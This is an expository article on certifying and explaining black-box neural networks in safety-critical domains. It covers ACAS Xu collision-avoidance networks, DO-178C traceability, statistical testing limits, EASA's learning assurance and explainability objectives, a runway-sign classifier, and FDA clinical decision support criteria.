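# Faithful explanations of black-box neural models in medicine, driving and aviation

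## Black-box models in medicine, driving and aviation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from data. Neural networks now help doctors read scans and help cars steer, and engineers have proposed them for systems that warn pilots of a collision. They are the standard example of a black-box model, because people can observe their inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other, even when they can see every parameter. This makes it hard to decide whether to approve a model for use, or whether to believe a particular output. One response is to ask for an explanation of the output. But a convincing explanation can be wrong, so it matters whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the computation that produced the output.

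### What a neural network computes

In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained small networks to stand in for a very large table of scores in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Seven numbers describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. For each combination of these numbers, the table holds a score for each of five options: no conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the option with the best score.

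*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that researchers use most, which consists of 45 separate networks. The networks divide the range of the last two numbers among them, so each takes only the other five as input. Each network has six layers of fifty units called neurons. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each of the five inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, which is written max(0, w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅ + b). Each later layer does the same with the fifty outputs of the layer before it, and five final weighted sums give the five scores. Each network has 13,305 weights and biases, and a person could work out one piece of advice by hand with about 13,000 multiplications.

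The computer sets those 13,305 parameters through training. They start out random, and the network performs badly at first. A loss function measures how far its scores are from the correct ones, and a procedure called backpropagation works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss. The computer makes these changes and repeats the cycle many times. Engineers choose the loss function, and their choice affects how well the network performs. With ordinary squared error, Julian and colleagues' network reproduced the table's turn advice in only 72 to 74 per cent of cases, because the best and second-best scores are often close together and a small error can swap them. When they switched to a loss that put a heavier penalty on underrating the best advice or overrating the rest, the figure rose to between 90 and 94 per cent.

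A chest X-ray classifier works the same way on a much larger scale. Its inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, labels on past images serve as the correct answers in training, and its output is a probability. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 90 per cent probability that an image contains a tumour.

### Two sources of opacity

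A model can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated to follow, and these problems need different remedies. If a company withholds the parameters, training data or design, a contract, regulator or court can require it to show them to an inspector without making them public. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allows for this in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which defines a system as auditable if assessors can examine its algorithms, data and design process, even if the intellectual property stays closed to everyone else.

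A neural network can be hard to understand even when all its weights are available. Researchers have had the ACAS Xu networks for years and can look up any weight, but a weight between a neuron in the third layer and one in the fourth means nothing in particular to a person. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers have also found that single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of feature at once, rather than to one recognisable thing such as a rib or a red light.

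A network may also solve a problem differently from the way a person would. Sharkey and colleagues describe image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. They also describe a small network that learned to do a form of clock arithmetic using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers recognised only afterwards. McDermid and colleagues note that noise too faint for a human eye to see can make an image model misclassify an object, because the model has learned different features from the ones people use. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes work on reverse-engineering networks as limited so far to toy models and small fragments of larger ones.

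Full access does allow testing. Boniol and colleagues compared the advice of five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks with the original tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of the states listed as free of conflict, but on only 57 to 70 per cent of those listed as requiring a turn. (The higher figures from 2018 came from a single network with all seven inputs, so the two results are not strictly comparable.) This is a serious finding, and nobody could have made it by reading the parameters without running the networks. The test doesn't explain why a network gets any particular state wrong. It was also possible only because each table gives the right answer for nearly 90 million states, and no such table exists for chest X-rays or street scenes.

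Software other than neural networks can also be opaque, to varying degrees. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners have carried since the 1990s, consists of if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing any of the rules can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. Still, an engineer can trace a piece of TCAS advice back to the rules that produced it and read them, which isn't possible with a neural network's output.

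### Explanations and readable models

An explanation is a statement, picture or program that someone offers as the reason a model gave a particular output, whether or not it is the true reason. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation more broadly, as the information provided from the model to the user, and writes E(f) for the explanation of a model f. Some models, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few blood values, are interpretable by design, which means that people can read and follow the model's own computation. Such a model is its own explanation, so E(f) = f and the two cannot differ.

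A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a model that was not built to be readable. The procedure might highlight the parts of an X-ray that raised the predicted probability of a tumour, fit a small readable model that imitates the network near one input, or pick out representative examples from the data. Because the explanation is separate from the network, it may be wrong about how the network works. McDermid and colleagues warn that people will place unjustified trust in a system if its interpretations look more rigorous and complete than they are.

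The words "interpretability" and "explainability" have no settled meanings in the literature. Subhash and colleagues treat interpretable machine learning and explainable AI as synonyms. Sharkey and colleagues use "interpretability" for the whole field, with models that are interpretable by design as one branch of it. EASA defines explainability as a system's capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how it produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It treats an explanation as one instance of that information. EASA also separates the information that makes a model interpretable, which mostly interests engineers and authorities, from the information a pilot or controller needs to understand a result. An author who uses either word may mean a model that people can understand directly or a separate account of an opaque model.

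### Terms from safety regulation

Certification is an authority's formal, evidence-based decision that people may use a system for a stated purpose. The authority decides how much evidence of careful development to require based on the assurance level, a grade that reflects how bad a failure would be. Aviation rules rank failures from minor to catastrophic. For conventional software, part of the evidence is traceability, the documented link from each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it. But EASA (2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully capture behaviour that a system has learned from data.

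A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The argument and evidence hold only within the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is designed to work. For a car, these might be dry roads, daylight and a particular city. EASA adapted its definition of "operational design domain" from a standard for automated driving. It applies the term to the learned component alone and uses "operational domain" for the conditions that the whole system has to meet.

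### An X-ray, a junction and a converging aircraft

In a hospital, a neural network estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows a tumour, and a clinician acts on the result. The patient has the most at stake but doesn't use the system. The decision may take minutes or days, so the clinician can usually look at the image again, ask a colleague or order another scan. If both the network and the clinician miss a tumour, the disease goes untreated. A false alarm frightens the patient and leads to more tests, perhaps including a biopsy. Because the clinician has time to read an explanation and may change the decision because of it, a persuasive explanation that misdescribes the network's computation can do harm.

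A driving model uses camera images to decide whether to stop at a junction, for a red light or for someone stepping off the kerb. The car carries out the decision itself, and the people inside may never see the model's individual outputs. Failing to stop can kill a pedestrian, while braking unnecessarily risks a collision from behind. The two errors are not equally bad, and McDermid and colleagues note that a developer may accept many false alarms, such as mistaking a life-size figure in a bus advertisement for a pedestrian, in order to miss fewer real pedestrians. At 50 kilometres per hour a car covers about 14 metres every second, so nobody has time to study an explanation before the car brakes. A car that asks its driver to take over is a partial exception, since the driver has to understand the request well enough to act on it. Explanations of the decision to stop are mostly useful to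 regulators beforehand and to accident investigators or courts afterwards.

Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection, used when route planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It acts mostly in the final minute. The *ACAS Safety Letter NOV* (2022), which describes an older version of TCAS, puts the first warning at 20 to 48 seconds before the aircraft are closest. That warning only prompts the crew to look out and be ready. If the threat grows, the system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to manoeuvre in a certain way, and the pilot carries it out. The TCAS logic assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. On airliners the advisory is always vertical, for example to climb, descend or level off. Only the variants for unmanned aircraft issue advisories to turn, and the pilots of those aircraft, if there are any, are on the ground.

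An error can kill everyone aboard two aircraft. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instructions, which conflicted with the advice from the collision avoidance system TCAS. Katz and colleagues list the system's fixed assumptions about how aircraft will behave among the factors in the collision. Such accidents are now extremely rare, at roughly one for every 650 million hours of jet transport flight, or one every eight or nine years at present traffic. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft carries it, and by about 62 if both do and both crews obey. However, unnecessary alerts distract pilots and wear down their trust in the advice. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) states that the safety benefit depends on pilots following the advice promptly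 and accurately, which leaves them little time to read reasons for it.

The aviation case, unlike the other two, is partly hypothetical. TCAS runs on hand-written rules, and its successors in the ACAS X family run on tables that engineers computed in advance. Researchers turned to neural networks to save memory. The turn-advice table for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the certified computers on many aircraft, and Julian and colleagues got their network down to 2.4 megabytes. According to EUROCONTROL, even the table-based version of ACAS Xu did not yet have approval for European airspace as of April 2025. The networks are still useful to study because the tables give the correct advice for comparison.

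The three cases raise the same questions. Why is a neural network so hard to certify, when authorities have been certifying complicated software for decades? What makes an explanation faithful, and do the usual kinds qualify? Would it help to limit the network to recognising named symbols, such as "pedestrian ahead", and leave the decision to a program that people can read, as the designers of some neurosymbolic systems propose?

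## Why a neural network is hard to certify

Complexity alone can't be what makes a network hard to certify. The usual argument is about evidence:

1. Authorities trust critical software because engineers can trace its code to written requirements and derive tests from those requirements.
2. A trained network gets its behaviour from data, and no part of it answers to a single requirement.
3. Tests on the finished network cannot make up for that missing link.
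4. A network in a critical role therefore lacks the kind of evidence on which authorities rely.

The argument is strong for the most critical systems and much weaker for minor ones, and regulators have so far based their limits on a similar distinction.

### Requirements, code and tests

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes requirements tracing under DO-178C, the airborne software standard that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) apply. The standard has five assurance levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. At level A, engineers write four layers of description, each more detailed than the last: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. They must be able to trace every system requirement down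 to the code and the tests, and every element of the code back up to a system requirement.

Suppose a system must sound an alert when another aircraft is less than 30 seconds away. A high-level requirement might specify that the software estimates the time by dividing the distance by the closing speed. A low-level requirement would deal with aircraft that are flying apart, for which the closing speed is negative and the division gives a meaningless negative time. A few lines of code implement each low-level requirement, and the tests are based on the same requirements. They check that the alert sounds with 29 seconds left, but not with 31 seconds left or when the aircraft are flying apart.

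Tracing code back to the requirements exposes any code that no requirement calls for. Zietsman notes that such code counts as a certification finding even if it works correctly. Engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code runs during tests derived from the requirements. If a line never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose. DO-178C requires structural coverage at levels A to C but not at level D, where a failure has only minor effects.

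Certifying airborne software does not produce a failure rate. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Safety engineers set numerical targets for hardware but give software only an assurance level. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that no recorded commercial crash was due to a failure in software certified under these guidelines. That record depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were dangerous. Tracing code to its requirements shows that the code does what engineers specified and nothing else, but it can't show that they specified the right thing.

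### What training removes

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, describes how this method breaks down for a neural network. Developers of a sign detector use training images to convey what they want, instead of writing requirements that define a sign pixel by pixel. The resulting weights mean nothing to a reader, so nobody can link a requirement to the weights that fulfil it. Structural coverage is not useful either, because every neuron takes part to some degree in processing every input, so a single test image can produce 100 per cent coverage.

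Randomness isn't the main obstacle to certifying neural networks in aviation, because EASA restricts its guidance to networks that have stopped learning. Pai points out that such a network is deterministic, so a given input always produces the same output, right or wrong. Zietsman argues that DO-178C breaks down because AI systems are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to different outputs. This is true of language models that pick their words by sampling. Determinism makes errors repeatable, which helps investigators, but it also makes them systematic. Every aircraft that carries the network will get the same wrong answer from the same image, and nobody knows in advance which images will cause errors.

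Missing requirements and missing links between requirements and parts of the network are separate problems. The ACAS Xu networks lack only the links, because the original tables can serve as requirements. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes certification work that treats such a table as the formal specification. A chest X-ray classifier lacks both the links and the requirements, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are tumours. This is also the main reason for using a network. No part of either kind of network corresponds to a single requirement, but this is a much bigger obstacle to certifying the classifier.

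### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free trials to make this chance at most 5 per cent. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−pn), so the condition becomes pn ≥ ln 20. Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, testers need about 3/p trials without a failure.

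Levy and Perl give one failure per billion hours as the limit for a critical function such as flight control. Demonstrating that by testing would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Going by the mid-air collision figures, jet transports fly roughly 75 million hours a year, so the test would take up the whole fleet for about 40 years. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the same calculation for self-driving cars. To demonstrate that they match the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. If one failure occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p, where p is the failure rate to be demonstrated. If the developers then retrain the network, the count strictly starts again, because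 the result is a new network.

The same formula gives very different answers at different assurance levels. The targets below are the usual ones for large airliners.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
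| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would meet the level C figure in one year and the level B figure in a century.

Pai expects regulators to give machine-learning components numerical targets, unlike ordinary software, and works through an example with one of the less demanding targets. A camera system warns the crew if they are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. A missed warning counts as minor because the pilot is also looking out for signs, so the target for the whole function is one failure per 1,000 flight hours. After Pai divides this among the parts of the system and allows for two signs per flight, the detector may miss about 2 signs in 10,000. By the 3/p rule, a development team could demonstrate that by testing the detector on 15,000 signs without a miss, which is feasible. The detector also gets 12 successive images of each sign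 and need not recognise it in all of them, but this helps less than it seems to because a sign half covered in snow looks much the same in every image.

Pai also defines a network's failure probability as the sum, over all possible inputs x, of P(x) × 1(x), where P(x) is the probability of meeting that input in service and 1(x) is one if the network gets it wrong and zero if it gets it right. The result depends on the surroundings as much as on the network. A detector that made no errors at three sunny airports may fail much more often at a foggy one, even with the same weights, so test hours count towards the 3/p total only if the test conditions resemble those in service.

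In simulation, a thousand computers, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would get through 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. Engineers can shorten this much further by simulating only dangerous encounters. If these happen once in 10,000 flight hours, one failure per billion hours is the same as one failure per 100,000 encounters, and 300,000 simulated encounters are enough. Both methods assume that the simulator matches what the network would meet in reality, and the shortcut also requires an accurate figure for how often dangerous encounters occur. Assuming a realistic simulator is reasonable for ACAS Xu, whose input is seven numbers. Realism is much harder to achieve for a camera, since the simulator has to reproduce glare, dirt and worn paint, and a network may react to differences that people don't notice. Engineers then need real data to check the simulator,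 and such data are scarce for rare events.

Another way to reduce the number of trials is to estimate the probability of rare failures from common results. Levy and Perl recommend a method called RoMA, which makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time. If those scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, the curve gives the probability that confidence in a wrong answer will exceed a chosen threshold. On ACAS Xu networks, the estimates came within 1 per cent of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. But there are no observations far out in the tail, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that some systems don't fit it. The method also examines only small changes to known inputs, so it misses kinds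 of scene that the developers never thought of.

Testing can therefore provide much of the evidence for certification at level D and perhaps at level C. For it to do so at level A, someone would first have to show that a simulator is accurate to a standard that is itself very hard to test.

### EASA's substitute for traceability

EASA responds by looking for assurance in the data and the training, since it can't get it from the code. Its 2024 concept paper calls this learning assurance and defines it as the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The component must meet its requirements, perform well on new data, and withstand disturbances.

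Conventional development follows a V shape, in which engineers work down from system requirements to code and then back up through tests of larger and larger assemblies. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the component that contains the network from those of the whole system, as they would for any other part.
2. They define the operational design domain by listing the conditions that matter and the range of each. For a camera these include brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes.
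3. They set requirements for the data, such as where they come from, how accurate the labels are and whether they represent the whole domain. They keep separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
4. They train the network and test it on the data they held back. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA also wants a numerical bound on how far performance could fall on new data.
5. They convert the finished network to run on the aircraft's computer, show that the conversion has not made it worse, and test it again as part of the whole system.

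The engineers repeat these steps as often as necessary, for instance by collecting more images of fog if the detector does badly in fog.

The operational design domain takes the place of the tracing used for ordinary software. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the latest draft of the guidance, EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who can't link an output to a rule can still show that it arose under declared conditions, that the training data covered those conditions and that the network performed well in them during testing. This is real evidence, but it concerns the inputs and results and doesn't explain the computation between them.

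It is also hard to show that the evidence covers the whole operating domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small boxes and checking each one. The number of boxes grows very quickly. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) lists three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. These make 1,296 combinations, including unlikely ones such as snow in San Diego, and two more conditions with ten values each would make 129,600. Conditions that nobody lists are a worse problem. If reflections from a wet runway confuse the detector but the team never thought of them, the evidence will look complete once every box is checked.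 *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA does not specify which tools and processes developers should use to meet its objectives.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is instead concerned about emphasizing the development process at the expense of the finished model. It wants applicants to measure the model itself, including its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. DO-178C is also largely about process, but that process produces code that an independent reviewer can read. Even careful development of a neural network produces a file of numbers, so the FAA has good reason to want separate evidence about the result.

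### The limit on critical uses

In 2024 EASA announced that it would at first accept no machine learning in components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, or at the equivalent levels in air traffic management. It would accept networks that learn from unlabelled data only in components at level D. It cited limited operating experience and the lack of agreed ways to meet some of the objectives for the most critical uses. EASA did not cite the 3/p calculation, but the levels it excluded are those at which failure-free testing becomes impractical rather than just expensive.

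Two later drafts could change this. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that learn by trial and error, to symbolic AI, and to operations in which the human user may be absent. EASA did not mention the limit on levels A and B when it announced either draft, so it is unclear whether the limit will survive, and the other evidence is mixed. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the new rules, names the 2024 paper as their basis. But mefby describes a provision in Issue 03 that would lower the required assurance level by one step if an AI system makes operations safer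 overall, except where a failure would be most catastrophic. Even if the limit stayed, that provision might let some level B functions qualify as level C. In September 2026 EASA was still calling Issue 03 a proposal, so the 2024 text is the latest final version.

The industry standard meant to support these rules has the same limit. A joint European and American group is writing it under two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected a first edition in mid-2026 that would cover only levels C and D, because the group had not agreed on anything for A or B. According to Zietsman, the target had moved to December by June 2026. In August, Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming.

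The FAA has been working case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a fuel-efficient cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, and the FAA formally agreed on what evidence would show that the function complied with the rules.

### A runway-sign classifier at level C

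The most detailed public attempt at level C is the runway-sign classifier of Dmitriev and colleagues. For this research case study, the team used its own workflow, built on existing standards, rather than EASA's W-shaped process. The team had already taken an earlier version, which only showed signs to the pilot, through level D. The level C version can trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking, for example if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without clearance. A third version, for aircraft that taxi themselves, would need level A or B, and the team left it for later.

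The team reached level C by using two networks that each met only level D. Different people built the networks, using different designs, programming languages and flight simulators for the training images. A conventional program called a safety monitor compares their outputs. If the networks disagree about the type of sign, or if the boxes they draw around it overlap by less than 32 per cent of their combined area, the monitor marks the output as invalid. To replace some of the missing traceability, the team treated the training images as requirements and tagged each file with the conditions it represented. An auditor can trace the requirement for fog to the images of fog, but can't tell from this how the network behaves in fog.

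The design depends on the two networks making different mistakes. Separate teams and data make that more likely, but both simulators could leave out the same real-world effect, and a badly worn sign is hard for any detector. The team chose the 32 per cent threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, not to catch a given share of errors. EASA's 2024 paper rules out lowering the assurance level of items within a machine-learning component, which appears to close this route in Europe. The study shows that developers can organise the evidence for level C, but not how often the system would fail at a real airport.

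### Ordinary software and human experts

One objection is that this holds networks to a standard that nothing else meets. Engineers struggle to predict how even the readable rules of TCAS interact, and nobody has tested conventional flight software for 3 billion hours either. Pilots and radiologists are even less traceable, since no examiner can link a requirement to part of a brain. Authorities license them based on exams, supervised practice and a record of good work, so on this view a network with a better record should qualify too.

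The objection works against a demand for complete traceability for its own sake, but it is weaker against a demand for some substitute. Reviewers can read a rule in conventional software and work out what it will do in untested cases, even if they can't foresee how all the rules will interact. Exams are informative about people because examiners know a great deal about how people learn. Someone who can identify a fish in a photograph can almost certainly still identify it without an angler's fingers in the picture, while an image model may not. People also make different mistakes from one another, so a second pilot or radiologist catches many of them, whereas copies of one network all make the same mistake. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that calling a system "AI" does not make a lower level of control or understanding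 necessary.

A long service record could eventually resolve much of this, as it does for people. For a level A function, though, that record would have to come from flights on which the network could already cause a catastrophe, or from years of running it alongside the existing system without letting it act.

### What an explanation could add

A faithful explanation would help most with conditions that nobody listed. Suppose a sign detector relies partly on the lamp beside each sign. A team that learned this from an explanation could add images with the lamp off, and add the lamp's state to the operational design domain, before the aircraft reached an airport with a broken lamp. Explanations could also help engineers find out why a test failed, and help investigators after an accident. EASA's explainability objectives mention both uses.

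Restoring traceability would require an account of the network's whole computation in terms that engineers could match to requirements, and reverse-engineering has not yet produced one. Even a complete account would not supply a missing specification. It might show exactly how a network separates tumours from healthy tissue, but doctors would still have to judge whether that is the right way to do it. It also would not show that the test data resemble the patients or airports the network will be used for.

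An explanation could reduce testing only if it held for untested inputs. For example, if engineers could establish that the sign detector ignores the time of day, they could merge the four times of day and cut the 1,296 combinations to 324. Highlighting the important pixels in each test image would not justify this, even if the highlighting were perfectly faithful, because it describes only images they have already tested.

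## Which explanations the rules ask for

Regulators in medicine, driving and aviation all specify what people must be able to learn about an automated system. Few of their rules require an explanation to be faithful, and none comes with a test of faithfulness. Most aim to help users act sensibly on an output or investigators reconstruct an accident, and information can serve either purpose without describing the model's computation.

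### Explanations for engineers, authorities and investigators

Aviation has the most detailed requirements. EASA's definition of explainability calls for reliable information on how a system produces its results, which, taken literally, rules out unfaithful explanations. The agency's 2024 concept paper, which is guidance and not law, sets separate objectives for experts, including engineers, authorities and accident investigators, and for the pilots and controllers who use the system.

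The company applying for approval has to list which experts need explanations (objective EXP-01), what each group needs (EXP-02) and which methods will provide it (EXP-03). The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. They can cover the whole network or a single output. For image networks, EASA's examples include finding the images that activate part of a network most strongly, and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to one output. EASA calls these examples illustrative and expects research to change them.

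Several other objectives under the same heading have little to do with the reasons for an output. The system should indicate the level of confidence in its output (EXP-04) and monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits (EXP-05 to EXP-07). A runway-sign detector could report 95 per cent confidence, and warn the crew when fog takes it outside its operational design domain, without showing which features of a sign it uses.

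Under EXP-09, the applicant has to provide a way to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight. Recording should start automatically and continue for as long as the system operates, and on an aircraft the memory has to survive a crash. After an accident, investigators should be able to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and see when the system and the crew stopped cooperating properly. This may require images of what people did at their workstations.

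Such a record contains the network's inputs and outputs but not the reasons for the outputs. It could still help investigators find those reasons. A network that has stopped learning is deterministic, so investigators who have the network and its complete inputs can run it again, change one input at a time, and see which changes alter the output. They would then be producing the explanation themselves, and the applicant would not have to supply it.

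EASA doesn't require full insight into a neural network's inner design for approval. It acknowledges that learning assurance may not make that design transparent enough, and it has a separate set of measures for the risk that remains in those cases.

### Explanations for pilots and controllers

How much a pilot or controller needs to know depends on how much the system does. EASA requires nothing beyond existing cockpit design rules for systems that only sharpen a person's perception, such as a better traffic display. Specific requirements begin with systems that help someone choose, for example by suggesting an airport to divert to, and continue through systems that act under human oversight. If a system flies with no human user at all, nobody needs an explanation during the flight. Eight objectives cover the cases in between:

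- EXP-10: The applicant works out how much explanation each relevant output needs.
- EXP-11: The system presents explanations in a clear and unambiguous form.
- EXP-12: The explanation is relevant, which means that the user can judge from it whether the decision or action is appropriate.
- EXP-13: The level of detail suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system.
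- EXP-14: If the system allows customisation, users can adjust the level of detail themselves.
- EXP-15: The applicant decides when explanations will be available, given how urgent the situation is and what the user needs.
- EXP-16: Users can ask for an explanation, or for more detail.
- EXP-17: The applicant ensures that the explanation is valid.

EASA describes ways to comply with most of these requirements. A relevant explanation might include the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, the weight it gave to each factor, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the source of its data. The source matters because two pilots looking at different weather data may disagree without knowing why.

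The advice also covers when to explain. If a system can lower the undercarriage by itself, it should tell the crew beforehand, because the aircraft will handle differently. In an urgent situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation, which can come later. Training can also provide part of the explanation in advance, because a pilot who has learned how the system works can often infer why it did something. EASA calls this latent explainability. It suits collision-avoidance advisories, which leave the crew no time to read reasons.

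### A requirement without a test

EASA lists five attributes of a good explanation: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. It states that it develops all five in its objectives and means of compliance, but it does so only for the first four. The objective on validity, EXP-17, is a single sentence with no means of compliance.

The omission matters because an unfaithful explanation can meet every objective except EXP-17. Suppose an assistant recommends diverting to one of two airports and cites its longer runway, better weather and shorter flying time. All three reasons are true, but the network learned from one airline's past diversions and favours this airport because the airline has a base there. The explanation is clear, relevant, short and on time. The pilot can check each reason and would be right to accept the advice today. But the network may recommend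 the same airport on another day, when there is a storm over it, and the pilot could not have foreseen that from the explanation.

EXP-17 doesn't define "valid", either. An applicant might try to meet it by checking that the stated facts are true, as they are in this example, or by running trials in which pilots rate the explanations as sensible. Neither would show that the explanation matches the model's computation. EASA's definition of explainability favours the stricter reading, which requires that match, but an applicant who accepts it still has to invent a way to demonstrate the match.

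EXP-17 also applies only to explanations for users. EASA sets no matching objective for explanations given to engineers and authorities, who may rely on them as evidence that a system has no unintended behaviour. The objective seems more important for these explanations than for those given to users, because a misleading one may lead an authority to approve a fault for a whole fleet, while a misled pilot may make one bad decision.

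Nothing in EASA's descriptions of its two later drafts suggests that they fill the gap. EASA says NPA 2025-07 responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Halldale reports that EASA presents explainability as a way for operators to understand a system's limitations and intervene safely, and adds that organisations would have to keep traceable records. According to mefby's blog post, the proposed Issue 03 keeps the split between users and experts. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA wrote that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". The paper's list of questions that authorities could ask applicants includes how they have addressed explanations, alerts, override and training, but not how they know that the explanations are true.

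The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more than this. It told Halldale that it considers a system unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. Applied strictly, that standard would exclude most neural networks, however good the explanations attached to them.

### Decision support in American medicine

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Some software that advises clinicians escapes device regulation altogether, and one of the conditions concerns explanation. As the law firm Covington sets out, the software has to meet four criteria:

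1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The chest X-ray classifier fails the first criterion, so it is a regulated device no matter how well its output is explained. A program that meets all the criteria might read a patient's record, recommend stopping a drug, and display the potassium result of 6.2 and the clinical guideline behind the advice.

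The fourth criterion gives developers a strong incentive to provide explanations, since meeting it can spare them device regulation. But it requires that clinicians be able to check the advice, which they can do without knowing how the software produced it. If a language model generates a recommendation first and finds a supporting guideline afterwards, the clinician can still compare the guideline with the potassium result and see that the advice follows. The check is weaker against omissions. If the patient also has a heart condition that makes stopping the drug dangerous, and the displayed basis leaves it out, the clinician has to notice the omission without the software's help.

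The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026. Covington describes the changes as helpful clarifications that leave the overall approach in place. The 2022 version required software to offer a list of options, even if only one made clinical sense. The FDA will now not enforce this where a single recommendation is clinically appropriate, though it hasn't defined when that is. It may do the same for software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation, as long as a clinician stays involved and the software doesn't analyse the image itself.

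Other changes affect the explanation more directly. The FDA now puts more weight on giving clinicians the details that matter to the decision without overloading them. Recommendations must be based on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed literature. The FDA has also moved its restriction on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, because a clinician with no time may not be able to review the basis of a recommendation. The practical result is much the same, but the reasoning is better and matches EASA's view that an explanation is useless to someone who has no time to read it.

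It is unclear whether a neural network can meet the fourth criterion. What a network has learned from thousands of patient records is not an accepted source in the FDA's sense, and a clinician can't review it. The FDA announced the new guidance as part of its work on AI, but Covington points out that the text doesn't mention AI or deal with proprietary algorithms or new kinds of data.

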